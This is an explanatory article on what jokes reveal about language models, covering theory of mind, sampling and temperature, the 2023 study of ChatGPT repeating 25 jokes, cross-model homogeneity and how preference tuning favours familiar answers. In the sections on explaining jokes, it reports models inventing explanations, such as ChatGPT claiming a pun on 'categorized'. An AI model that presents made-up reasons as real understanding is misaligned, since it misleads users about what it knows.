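# What Jokes Reveal About Language Models: Theory of Mind and the Variety of Their Output

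## Jokes, theory of mind and training: the background

Computational humor is the study of how computer programs recognize, explain and produce jokes. The field began with small programs that assembled puns from dictionaries. It now deals mostly with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge collections of text to continue the text a user gives them. Researchers have used jokes to study two things about these models. The first is how varied their output is. A request for a joke has thousands of good answers, so if a model keeps giving the same few, the repetition reveals something about its training. The second is whether a model has a theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, know, want or intend, and to use that to predict or influence them. Some jokes depend heavily on this ability because they fail when the teller misjudges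 the listener.

### One short joke

In one joke, someone at a party asks a woman whether she remembers them from last year, and she answers that she never forgets a dress. In *Looking back* (Coulson, Urbach and Kutas, 2006), 81% of people who had to supply the last word themselves wrote "face". The setup creates that expectation, and "dress" breaks it. The answer makes sense again if it means that the woman remembers clothes and may not remember the person wearing them.

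Surprise is only part of this. For comparison, the psychologists used the ending "name", which is about as unexpected as "dress" (at most 5% of people offered either word) but doesn't change the listener's picture of the scene. They then tracked the eyes of 32 students reading both types of sentence. The students looked back at earlier words after 57% of the joke endings and 52% of the plain ones. The gap is small but held up across readers, and it fits the idea that people return to the setup to work out the new meaning.

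Mayerhofer and Schacht (2015), in *From incoherence to mirth*, added nonsensical endings to the comparison. In one of their 48 jokes, a fourteen-year-old asks for permission to wear a bra and makeup. The mother refuses and tells the child to eat up the soup, addressing the child as "my girl" (the plain ending), "my son" (the joke) or "my father" (the nonsensical ending). On a humor scale from 3 to 15, raters gave the joke endings 8.8 on average, the plain endings 5.4 and the nonsensical ones 5.5. "My father" breaks the expectation as thoroughly as "my son" does, but no other reading makes sense of it.

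This account of humor is called incongruity resolution. A punchline breaks an expectation and then makes sense under a second reading. Ritchie (1999), in *Developing the Incongruity-Resolution Theory*, set out its best-known version step by step. The setup has two readings, one so obvious that the audience overlooks the other. The punchline conflicts with the obvious reading and brings out the hidden one. Ritchie also complained that the theory is less precise than it appears. Some writers use "incongruity" for the clash between punchline and setup, others for the contrast between the two readings, and others for the oddness of the hidden reading. Some funny jokes lack at least one of these. The theory describes a large class of jokes well, but it does not define humor.

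It also doesn't explain why the same joke amuses one person and annoys another. McGraw and Warren (2010), in *Benign Violations*, proposed that people laugh when something violates their sense of how the world should be but seems acceptable or harmless at the same time. In one experiment, students read about a church that raffled off a Hummer SUV as a promotion. Churchgoers and non-churchgoers were about equally likely to be disgusted (65% and 69%), but 92% of non-churchgoers were amused, compared with 62% of churchgoers. When a credit union held the raffle, the two groups did not differ. Only 39 students read the church version, so the percentages are imprecise.

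The teller of the dress joke therefore has to estimate whether the listener knows the stock phrase about never forgetting a face, which a learner of English may not, and whether they will have settled on "face" before the last word arrives. If the narrator is a man, the joke also hints that he came to the party in a dress, which some audiences will take lightly and others will not. Yus (2013), in *Analyzing jokes with the Intersecting Circles Model of humorous communication*, similarly says that joke tellers predict what background a listener can call up, the steps by which they will interpret the words, and which cultural stereotypes they will recognize. Audience modelling means choosing what to say based on an estimate of what a particular listener knows, expects and finds acceptable.

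### Theory of mind, and acting on it

Psychologists usually test theory of mind with the false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983. A child watches a character put an object in one place and leave. Somebody moves the object while the character is away, and the experimenter asks the child where the character will look for it. A child who names the original place has separated what the character believes from what is true. Children acquire this ability at about four to six years old (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026).

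Bloom and German (2000) pointed out that the task also requires a child to follow two characters through a story and remember both locations, so a wrong answer may come from poor memory. A language model, on the other hand, may give a right answer because it saw the published test during training. Keller and Eisenmann describe how Ullman tried to get around this problem. He took a story in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, often still answered that the character believed the bag contained chocolate. Pi and colleagues later found that many such errors disappeared when the text stated that a person can see through a transparent bag. The model had apparently missed this fact about the bag, which is different from being unable to represent beliefs.

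For joke telling, the more important distinction is between understanding another's mind and using that understanding to decide what to do. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call these literal and functional theory of mind. They had language models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. Llama-2 70B Chat, an open model from 2023, predicted the opponent's next move correctly 92% of the time but hardly used its predictions. On a scale where perfect play loses 0 points per round and random play loses 1, the model lost 0.86. It would have lost 0.12 if it had played the winning reply to its own predictions.

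The models in that experiment are old, so the result doesn't show how a current one would play. More recent work still uses the distinction. *DialToM* (2026), a benchmark built on conversations, tests whether models can infer mental states separately from whether they can use them to predict where a dialogue will go. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the same split as a gap between knowing and doing. In humor, a model might correctly state that listeners will expect the word "face" and still write jokes with predictable endings.

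Jokes differ in how much theory of mind they require. In one riddle, a cookie cries because its mother has been "a wafer" so long, which sounds like "away for". *Who's Laughing Now?* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025) recounts how programs of the 1990s such as JAPE could produce puns by filling fixed templates from a database of word meanings and a record of pronunciations. That procedure doesn't require a guess about a particular listener, beyond the assumption that they speak English.

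In a riddle that Ritchie discusses, the teller asks for the difference between an elephant and a watermelon. The listener takes this for an ordinary riddle and says they don't know, and the teller replies that the listener would be a fine one to send to the store for a watermelon. The joke works only because the listener holds a false belief about what the teller is doing. It fails if the listener suspects a trap or answers that one of the two is a fruit. So the teller has to create the false belief, predict the reply it will produce and have the punchline ready.

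Sometimes the mistaken person is a character in the joke. A cartoon in *A Theory of Mind investigation into the appreciation of visual jokes* shows a man who mistakes the guitar pressing into his back for a gun, while the couple behind him do not know they are frightening him. To get the joke, the viewer must track what each of them believes. Samson, Zysset and Huber (2008), in *Cognitive humor processing*, separated cartoons of this type from visual puns, such as a drawing in which a single slanting line is the sea if one looks at the shark's fin and a mountainside if one looks at the skis. They also mention a rival view that all humor involves reading minds, and that dispute is still open.

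### How an assistant is made

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The result is called a base model. Given the request "Tell me a joke", a base model may produce a joke, but it may just as well produce three more requests, because a list of requests is also plausible text. Everything developers do after this initial training is called post-training.

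In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate good answers to example requests. After this stage, a model asked for a joke replies with one. In preference tuning, people judge which of two answers is better, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually trains a separate model to predict these judgments, then adjusts the assistant to give answers that this model rates highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate model and trains the assistant on the judged pairs themselves. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the answer, such as mathematics, but no program can verify that a joke is funny.

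The first of these stages rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that actually occurs. Loakman and colleagues see a conflict with humor here, because a joke needs something unexpected. They are partly right, but the training text contains jokes, so a model that predicts it well will give "dress" some probability, and more if the preceding lines read like a comedy routine. How often the model outputs "dress" depends on later training and on how the software picks a word from the probabilities.

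### Sampling, temperature and variety

At each step a model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next, and the software draws one at random in proportion. This is sampling, and it is why the same request can get different answers. A setting called temperature changes the odds before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that a model gives "face" 81%, "name" 15% and "dress" 4%:

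| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| face | 96% | 81% | 61% |
| name | 3% | 15% | 26% |
| dress | 0.2% | 4% | 13% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the model always answers "face". A high temperature produces "dress" more often, but it also makes every other unlikely word in every sentence more likely, and most of those words are wrong. Temperature also has little effect when the model gives one answer nearly all the probability. If the choice is between two words and one of them has a chance of 1 in 1,000, a temperature of 1.5 raises that to about 1 in 100.

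Output diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in wording or meaning. To measure differences in meaning, researchers commonly use a second model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two lists represents how much the answers differ in meaning, and the diversity score is the average distance over all pairs of answers.

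Suppose a model gives three answers: two wordings of the cookie riddle and a riddle about why birds fly south. If the distance between the two cookie riddles is 0.1 and each is 0.8 from the bird riddle, the average distance is (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.57. If the third answer were instead another wording of the cookie riddle, also 0.1 from the other two, the average would drop to 0.1. A count of shared words might miss this similarity, since the same joke can be told in very different words.

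Very different sets of answers can have the same average distance. Ten answers made up of five copies each of two jokes, 0.8 apart, score 0.44, and ten different jokes on a single theme could easily score the same. Gibberish also scores high. A low score is still a useful warning of mode collapse, in which a model's answers concentrate on a few likely ones when many would be acceptable. A familiar example is ChatGPT, which in early 2023 kept returning to the same 25 jokes.

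### Four tasks

Researchers test models on humor by asking them to tell a joke, explain a joke, predict what people will find funny, or write for a particular audience. In *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs*, a survey of work on memes and cartoons, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn against treating success at any of these tasks as a sign of a general sense of humor. A model can learn to label items as funny from recurring surface patterns, and getting better at labeling does not automatically make it better at explaining or telling jokes.

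Telling an old joke requires the least understanding, since a model can repeat it from its training text. A new joke is harder because the model has to find a punchline and keep it hidden until the end. Loakman and colleagues cite a failure that researchers have named lazy pun generation, as when a model writes that a sailor's pay was docked because he had trouble docking on time. The sentence spells out both senses of "dock", which leaves no surprise.

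When a model explains a joke, the punchline is already written. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, has said of a model that "if it can say why a joke's funny, it really does understand". An experiment in *Re-defining Humor Data Objects for AI Humor Research* (Arnett, Nguyen and Jiang, 2026) gives some reason for caution, because it suggests that an explanation can sound right but miss the joke. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, transcripts of talks with the audience's laughter marked, and asked why people had laughed. They accepted 17 of its 31 explanations. In many of the failures, the transcript lacked the picture or earlier remark that the joke depended on, and the model made up a reason. When the prompt told the model to check whether the text was sufficient, the researchers judged 27 of the 31 outputs correct.

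Predicting what people find funny means predicting an audience's taste. A model could learn from past votes that short captions win, and do well without being able to explain why a given caption is funny. Conversely, somebody may explain the church raffle joke perfectly and still guess wrongly who will laugh at it.

Writing jokes for an audience comes closest to functional theory of mind. The model has to write something new that suits what these listeners know and will tolerate, which may mean dropping the joke it would otherwise rate highest. Listeners also respond, and Arnett and colleagues describe humor as an exchange that includes what the teller does after a joke fails, such as clarifying it or apologizing. Their experiments so far mainly cover the explanations.

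## The same 25 jokes: ChatGPT in January 2023

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two computer scientists in Germany, Jentzsch and Kersting, noticed that it often told the same jokes. They suspected that it was repeating jokes from its training text, or even that its developers had given it a fixed list. To find out, they asked it for a joke a thousand times between January 22 and 31, 2023, and reported the results in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023).

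ChatGPT had no official programming interface at the time, so they entered the requests through its website with a small program, at no more than 74 an hour. They used ten wordings, such as "I would love to hear a joke", and opened a new conversation for each request so that earlier jokes could not influence later ones. One wording, which asked whether ChatGPT knew any good jokes, sometimes produced more than one joke, bringing the total to 1,008. Otherwise the wording made no noticeable difference.

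Many of the 1,008 answers were exact copies of one another. Without the copies, 348 different texts remained. A lot of these differed only in an opening line such as "How about this one" or in their line breaks, and once the researchers had stripped those out they had 128. They then grouped different wordings of the same pun. In one answer a bicycle falls over because it is two-tired, and in another it can't stand up by itself for the same reason, so the two count as one joke. This left 25 recurring jokes, which covered 917 of the 1,008 answers, or 91%. (The paper also gives the figure as 909, and the counts in its appendix add up to 920. The share is at least 90% in each case.)

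A few of the 25 jokes came up far more often than the rest. The one about the scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field appeared 140 times. The tomato that turned red because it saw the salad dressing appeared 122 times, the math book that was sad because it had so many problems 121 times, and the scientists who don't trust atoms because they make up everything 119 times. These four jokes account for 502 answers, just under half of the 1,008 and 55% of the 917. Thirteen of the 25 appeared fewer than 20 times each. On these counts, two people who each asked ChatGPT for a joke had about a 1 in 13 chance of getting the same one.

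All but one of the 1,008 jokes were a question and an answer. Jentzsch and Kersting found all 25 recurring jokes on the internet in the same words. The other jokes were less familiar, though about half were variations on the 25. In one, a man puts his money in a blender because he wants to make time fly, which is the punchline of a joke about a watch. In another, a physics book is sad because it has many formulas and few friends, which contains no pun.

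More specific requests produced more new material. ChatGPT answered a request for a joke about physics students with one about a student who broke up with a lab partner because there was no chemistry. It answered a request for a joke about cats with one about a cat that raised its paw to catch a snowflake. Jentzsch and Kersting tried these requests by hand and did not count the results, so the examples show only that ChatGPT could depart from its usual jokes.

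### Explaining and recognizing the jokes

In February 2023 the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why each of the 25 jokes was funny, and judged 23 of its explanations to be sound. ChatGPT could explain puns that depend on pronunciation, such as "two-tired", and puns that depend on a word's two meanings. It also explained that the joke about the chicken crossing the road is funny because the listener expects a clever answer but gets a plain one.

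One of the two failures involved a variation on that joke, in which the chicken crosses a playground to get to the other slide. The pun works only for a listener who remembers the original. ChatGPT missed the connection and proposed that "slide" also referred to sliding in baseball. The other failure involved a joke about a man who puts his money in the freezer because he wants cold hard cash. According to ChatGPT, "cold" also meant safe from theft.

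The researchers then asked ChatGPT to explain one of the jokes it had rarely produced, in which a cookie goes to the gym to get "a-cookie-dized". They could find no pun in it, but ChatGPT replied that the word played on "categorized" and that the cookie was trying to fit into a category. GPT-4o-mini made up reasons in much the same way in the experiment by Arnett and colleagues. The 23 sound explanations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the training text may well have included explanations of such famous puns, and later researchers have tested models on hundreds of jokes.

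For the third part of the study, Jentzsch and Kersting edited the 25 jokes by hand, removing the wordplay, the odd topic (a scarecrow became a scientist), the question-and-answer form, or a combination of these. Then they asked ChatGPT what kind of sentence each edited version was.

| Version | Sentences | Called a joke | Humor mentioned in passing | Humor not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
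| No wordplay | 19 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| No wordplay or odd topic | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| No question-and-answer form | 25 | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| No question-and-answer form or wordplay | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

They concluded that ChatGPT focused mostly on content and meaning, since no single feature was enough for it to call a sentence a joke. The numbers only partly support this. ChatGPT called 42% of the sentences jokes when they kept the form and topic but lost the pun, as when a coffee files a police report because it got "robbed" instead of "mugged". It called 36% jokes when they kept the pun but lost the question form. The form therefore seems to have mattered about as much as the pun.

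The test also had flaws that make it hard to conclude more. "A declarative sentence" is a reasonable answer to the question of what kind of sentence something is, even when the sentence is a joke, and this probably lowered the score of the jokes rewritten as statements. The editing was uneven too. The sentences without wordplay include one about a child who crosses the playground to get to the other slide, which still puns on "the other side". The researchers classified the sentences in the last row as keeping their odd topics, but they have mostly lost those as well.

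### Possible causes of the repetition

OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, and Jentzsch and Kersting guessed that the model had memorized its most frequent jokes during training, perhaps at that stage. They couldn't check, because OpenAI had not released the model, its training data or the human judgments, and they had no base model to compare it with. The guess is plausible, since human raters tend to prefer familiar text, a preference researchers call typicality bias. But counting ChatGPT's jokes can't show whether preference tuning, rather than something else, caused the repetition. To show that, a researcher would have to send the same requests to a model just before and just after preference tuning and see whether the 25 jokes became dominant between the two.

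Later work suggests that a model can repeat the same jokes without preference tuning. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-12B, an open base model, on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with example answers. They did no preference tuning. When they asked the fine-tuned model for a funny joke ten times, many of the answers were nearly the same. The answers included the atoms joke and a joke about a séance, which is also the setting of one of ChatGPT's 25.

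Ten answers are very few. OpenAI had also already tuned text-davinci-003, the model that wrote the Alpaca answers, on human preferences, so Mistral may have picked up its tendencies second-hand. The training method mattered too. Mistral's jokes varied much more when Klypa and Cherednichenko trained it on the same examples with a formula that gives more weight to poorly predicted words and keeps the model from putting too much probability on its top choices.

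There may also have been little wrong with ChatGPT's answers. A bare request for a joke gives no information about the listener, and a pun about a tomato will offend almost nobody, and listeners need little more than English to understand it. Because each request opened a new conversation, ChatGPT had no record of having told the joke before, and a real user would have heard it only once. As Jentzsch and Kersting point out, people mostly tell jokes they have heard elsewhere. But many listeners will already know the punchline of a famous joke, so it can't surprise them.

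The study didn't include a human comparison, so it doesn't show how much repetition is normal. The right comparison isn't obvious either. A thousand strangers telling one joke each would probably produce more variety than one person who told a joke a thousand times and forgot each occasion. ChatGPT was more like the one forgetful person, but its users are in the position of someone asking a stranger for a joke.

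The counts are evidence against a fixed list. If ChatGPT had picked evenly from a list of 25 jokes, each would have appeared about 37 times, give or take 6 or so. The actual counts range from 140 down to 5. A list that favored some jokes over others could produce such numbers, but it probably wouldn't include a nonsensical joke like the one about the man who blends his money to make time fly. The results look more like ordinary sampling from a model that gives a few jokes most of the probability. The temperature, which users of the website could not set, also affects how uneven the counts are.

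### Jokes from newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the thousand-request test on current models. Later tests of joke requests are much smaller, and the larger studies measure something else.

The online post *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?* describes an informal test of three leading models of early 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Asked for a funny joke, all three told the one about atoms. When each was asked for five more, the only overlap was a joke about skeletons that don't have the guts to fight, which is also among ChatGPT's 25.

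Readers of the post offered several explanations. The training text may contain published conversations in which a chatbot tells the atoms joke, which would teach newer chatbots that this is how a chatbot replies. Human raters at different companies may like the same inoffensive jokes. Developers also train models on one another's output and on the same public datasets. Nobody tested these ideas, and they could all be true.

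Axios' news article *AI asks* (November 2025) reports a slightly different test. The outlet asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI and Grok for the funniest joke they knew, and again found that some answers copied others. The article also mentions that when 404 Media asked Google's video generator Veo 3 for clips of stand-up comedy, it kept producing men who told the same joke. These are anecdotes, but they make it unlikely that the problem ended with the 2023 version of ChatGPT.

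In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison of 20 leading models and human writers, using prompts that have many good answers. The models' answers varied less than the writers' did, and larger models' answers often varied less than those of smaller models from the same family. The models gave more varied answers when they were shown their earlier ones and asked for another. That may be why the request for five more jokes produced so much more variety than the first request. It also means that tests in fresh conversations, like the one from 2023, measure models at their most repetitive.

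A model that never repeats itself may still have taken every joke from the internet. Amir (2025) complained in *Are AI-generated Jokes Truly Original?* that researchers often assume AI-written jokes are original without checking. Amir, Ngo and colleagues (2026) tested ways to check originality automatically in *Navigating the Joke Space*. They used 200 jokes each from GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4, and 80 from a benchmark built with the joke-writing program Witscript. Three professional comedians rated all 480 for originality and funniness.

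The researchers compared each joke with a million English jokes from Reddit. One measure was how much its full text differed from the Reddit jokes. For the other measures, they first picked out the words or phrases that create the clash between the joke's two readings, which in the scarecrow joke might be "scarecrow" and "award". They then calculated how far apart these phrases are in meaning, and how often they appear together in the Reddit jokes compared with chance.

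The difference from existing jokes and the distance in meaning each had a correlation of 0.37 with the comedians' ratings of originality, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The measures based on words appearing together reached 0.23 to 0.25, and a combination of the best three predictors reached 0.40. The comedians often disagreed with one another, which limited how well any measure could predict their ratings. The researchers estimate that the combination captured 82% of the variation that any measure could have predicted.

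These correlations show how well the measures work, but not whether GPT-5.4 is more original than GPT-4o or how often either model repeats a joke. Someone repeating the 2023 test could use the measures to sort a thousand answers into old and new jokes, which Jentzsch and Kersting had to do by hand and with internet searches.

### Similar answers from different models

The kind of repetition seen with the atoms joke also occurs outside humor. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 real chatbot requests that have no single right answer, 50 times each. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning on a scale where identical texts score 1. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote an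 identical motto for a social media page.

The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. In a plot of all the answers, a large group compared time to a river and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Jiang and colleagues named shared training data, preference tuning and text written by other models as possible causes, but did not determine which were responsible.

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that, because they share a topic and usually a format. They measured pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time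 as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The effect is therefore real, but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and many other images appeared less often. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. ChatGPT's jokes were similarly distributed, with a few common jokes and many rare ones, but no single joke was nearly as common as the river.

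If the alternatives are already there, a different request might bring them out. When the researchers told the models to write as a poet known for startling images, the answers varied much more by the researchers' measures of meaning. But the estimated number of different ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, so much of the added variety may have been in the wording.

The river is also one of the oldest metaphors for time, so a group of people might well choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers online for comparison, but did not use them because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

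A study of short stories, *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026), avoided this problem with older material. It took 44 writing prompts from a Reddit forum, with four human stories for each, and had ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write stories from the same prompts. Human judges read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar plot. When the first story came from a model and the other two came from a different model and a person, the judges picked the other model's story 91% of the time.

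This human check covered only 100 sets of stories, so the researchers also used automatic comparisons, which agreed with the human judges about 80% of the time. A human story was closer to another human story than to a model's in only 31% of these automatic comparisons. If people and models were equally varied, the figure would be about 50%. Neither raising the temperature nor telling the models what to avoid made much difference.

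## The coffee joke: why preference data favors familiar answers

Jentzsch and Kersting could only guess that training on human feedback had led ChatGPT to repeat its 25 jokes. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could happen. One of its examples is a request for a joke about coffee. Many coffee jokes are about equally good, and a base model gives each of them some probability. If the people who compare answers slightly prefer familiar ones, preference tuning can amplify that preference until the model nearly always tells the same joke. As a remedy, the paper proposes asking the model for five jokes and the probability of each.

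### From raters' taste to a repeated joke

Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have come across before, and that they judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to read. Zhang and colleagues expected to find the same typicality bias in people who rate a model's answers. To put it into a formula, they needed a measure of how familiar an answer is. They used the probability that the base model gives it, which tends to be higher for common text. The score that raters give an answer is then

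score = quality + α × log p

where p is the answer's probability under the base model, log is the natural logarithm and α is the weight of familiarity. If α is zero, only quality counts. If α is positive, the more familiar of two equally good answers scores higher.

Besides rewarding high scores, RLHF penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. Without the penalty, the model could end up giving only the single answer with the highest score. The training therefore maximizes

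average score − β × (distance from the base model)

The distance is the average of log(q/p) over the tuned model's answers, where q is the tuned model's probability for an answer and p is the base model's. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. A larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the base model.

At the best possible set of probabilities, the value of score − β × log(q/p) must be the same for every answer. If it were higher for one joke than for the rest, shifting a little probability toward that joke would raise the total. It follows that q is proportional to p × e^(score/β). With the formula for the score filled in, this becomes

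q ∝ p^γ × e^(quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, and raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 makes likely answers even more likely. Lowering the temperature T does the same, with 1/T as the exponent instead of γ, except that it applies to each token rather than to the whole answer.

A preference for familiar wording does little harm when a question has one right answer, because the quality term decides the outcome. Among equally good jokes, the quality term cancels out, so only familiarity separates them.

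### Four equally good jokes

Suppose that four coffee jokes are equally good and that the base model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Let α be 0.57, one of the researchers' estimates, and let β be 0.1, an illustrative value. Then γ is 6.7. After tuning, the most familiar joke gets about 87% of the probability and the next one 13%, while the other two together get less than 1%. Two people who each asked for one of these jokes would get the same one 30% of the time from the base model and 77% of the time from the tuned model.

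A rare joke can still win if it is good enough. Researchers usually convert choices between two answers into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two scores determines the chance that one answer beats the other. In this example, the rarest joke would become as likely as the most familiar one if raters who ignored familiarity preferred it 72% of the time. If α were zero, they would need to prefer it only 53% of the time.

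The formula also shows that a model can lose variety without any typicality bias. Suppose two jokes are equally familiar, and 60% of raters prefer one of them only because tastes differ. With β at 0.1, the tuned model produces that joke about 98% of the time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge earlier work that attributed the loss of variety to the training method, and they present typicality bias as an additional cause that would remain even if the method were perfect. In practice the two causes are hard to separate, because jokes are rarely exactly equal in quality.

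### How much raters prefer familiar text

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They collected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt in which both answers had the same correctness rating. The answer with the higher probability under the base model also tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5. Both estimates had a standard error of 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

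The researchers also checked four other preference datasets with five smaller base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This evidence is weaker because they did not match these pairs on correctness, which most of the datasets don't rate separately. The preferred answers may simply have been better. One of the datasets uses GPT-4's judgments, so it doesn't measure human taste directly.

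The estimates of α must be converted before they can be used in the formula for γ. Long answers have much lower probabilities than short ones, so the researchers averaged the log-probability over the tokens of each answer, whereas the formula uses the total. For a joke of 20 tokens, the average is a twentieth of the total, so an α of 0.57 for the average corresponds to about 0.03 for the total. With β still at 0.1, γ is then only about 1.3, and the most familiar of the four jokes gets 44% of the probability instead of 87%. If β were 0.01, it would get 71%. The argument therefore shows that a bias toward familiar text reduces variety, but not by how much.

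It is also unclear how well findings from helpfulness ratings apply to jokes. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, completeness or tone, and common phrasing is often clearer. A rater who prefers the clearer answer is judging quality, even though the formula counts part of that preference as typicality bias. With jokes, familiarity may be a disadvantage. A rater who has already heard the joke about why scientists don't trust atoms might mark it down for being old, but might also prefer it to an unfamiliar pun that takes effort to understand.

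A direct test would take pairs of jokes that one group of people had rated equally funny, show them to a second group as a chatbot's answers, and check whether that group preferred the more common joke. Zhang and colleagues did not run such a test.

### Asking for five jokes with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. The user can also ask only for unlikely answers, such as those with probabilities below 0.10. The researchers found that lower limits produced more variety.

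They start with the worst case, a model that has only one possible reply to each request. When someone asks it for a coffee joke, it always gives the most familiar one. When someone asks for five, it always gives the same five, and a program that picks one at random will return each of them 20% of the time. If the reply includes a probability for each joke, the program can use those to pick instead. With a long enough list and accurate probabilities, its picks would match the variety of the base model.

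The proof shows only that such a reply could exist. To see how close models come to giving one, the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and give a probability for each, then compared these with how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. The two sets of numbers were similar. But there are only 50 states, and nobody can list every coffee joke, so the same comparison can't be made for jokes.

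The main joke test covered 100 topics, such as octopuses, from a Reddit forum for dad jokes, with 30 jokes on each topic for each method. The models included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. When a model was asked for five jokes at a time, all five counted toward the 30, so no program used the probabilities to choose among them. Asking for probabilities could therefore help only by changing which jokes the model wrote.

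On an automatic measure of differences in meaning, Verbalized Sampling produced the most varied jokes. Zhang and colleagues also asked people to rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |

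For jokes, asking for a list accounts for 1.10 of the 1.18 points gained, or 93%. The remaining 0.08 could easily be chance, since the study had only about 30 pairs of jokes for each method. For stories, nearly all of the gain came with the probabilities. The difference may have to do with length. A model can fit many short answers into one list and avoid repeating itself, which is harder with stories.

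In one of the paper's examples, the researchers asked the model five times for a joke about cars, and each time it told the same one, about a car that got a flat tire from a fork in the road. With Verbalized Sampling, it told five different jokes, including one about a sheep that drives a Lamb-orghini. Five requests for a joke about drinking produced five variations on the atoms joke, now set in a bar. With Verbalized Sampling, the model told one about a person on a whiskey diet who has already lost three days.

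More varied jokes are not necessarily new. The whiskey diet is an old joke, and one of the five car jokes reused the "two-tired" pun that ChatGPT kept telling in 2023. The people in the study rated how different the jokes were but not how funny they were, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the quality. Across the creative writing tasks, asking for a list lowered the quality scores somewhat, whether or not the list included probabilities, though less so for the larger models.

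### Do the probabilities help?

Later comparisons also suggest that most of the gain in variety comes from asking for a list of answers rather than from asking for their probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models for every answer they could generate, with or without probabilities. They used 92 prompts from NoveltyBench, including a request for a funny joke. Their measure adds up the quality scores of all the distinct answers and divides by the highest total possible. After 200 answers, GPT-4o scored 24.8% with the plain request and 19.6% when it also had to give probabilities. For Llama 8B, a small open model, the scores were 26.1% and 23.8%.

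With a prompt closer to the original wording of Verbalized Sampling, probabilities helped a little, raising GPT-4o from 16.9% to 17.5% and Llama from 24.6% to 25.5%. But both models did better with the plain request, so the wording seems to matter more than the probabilities. This comparison covers only two older models, and Zhang and colleagues found that more capable models benefit more from their method.

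Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a newer comparison, *Gacha Decoding*, that included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They found that simply asking for a list often produced more variety than Verbalized Sampling did. They suspect that their result differs from the original one because they tuned list length and collected up to 512 answers per prompt, while earlier studies collected about 8 to 32. They tested chat requests, fiction and image descriptions, but not jokes specifically.

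Liu and colleagues found that answers got worse as a list went on. They also tested a larger set of real chatbot requests, picking a model at random for each one. When they collected 50 answers one at a time, about 14 were distinct and the average quality was 4.9 out of 10. When the model listed as many answers as it could, about 28 of the 50 were distinct, but the average quality fell to 3.7. Someone who wants a single good joke may be better off asking for just one.

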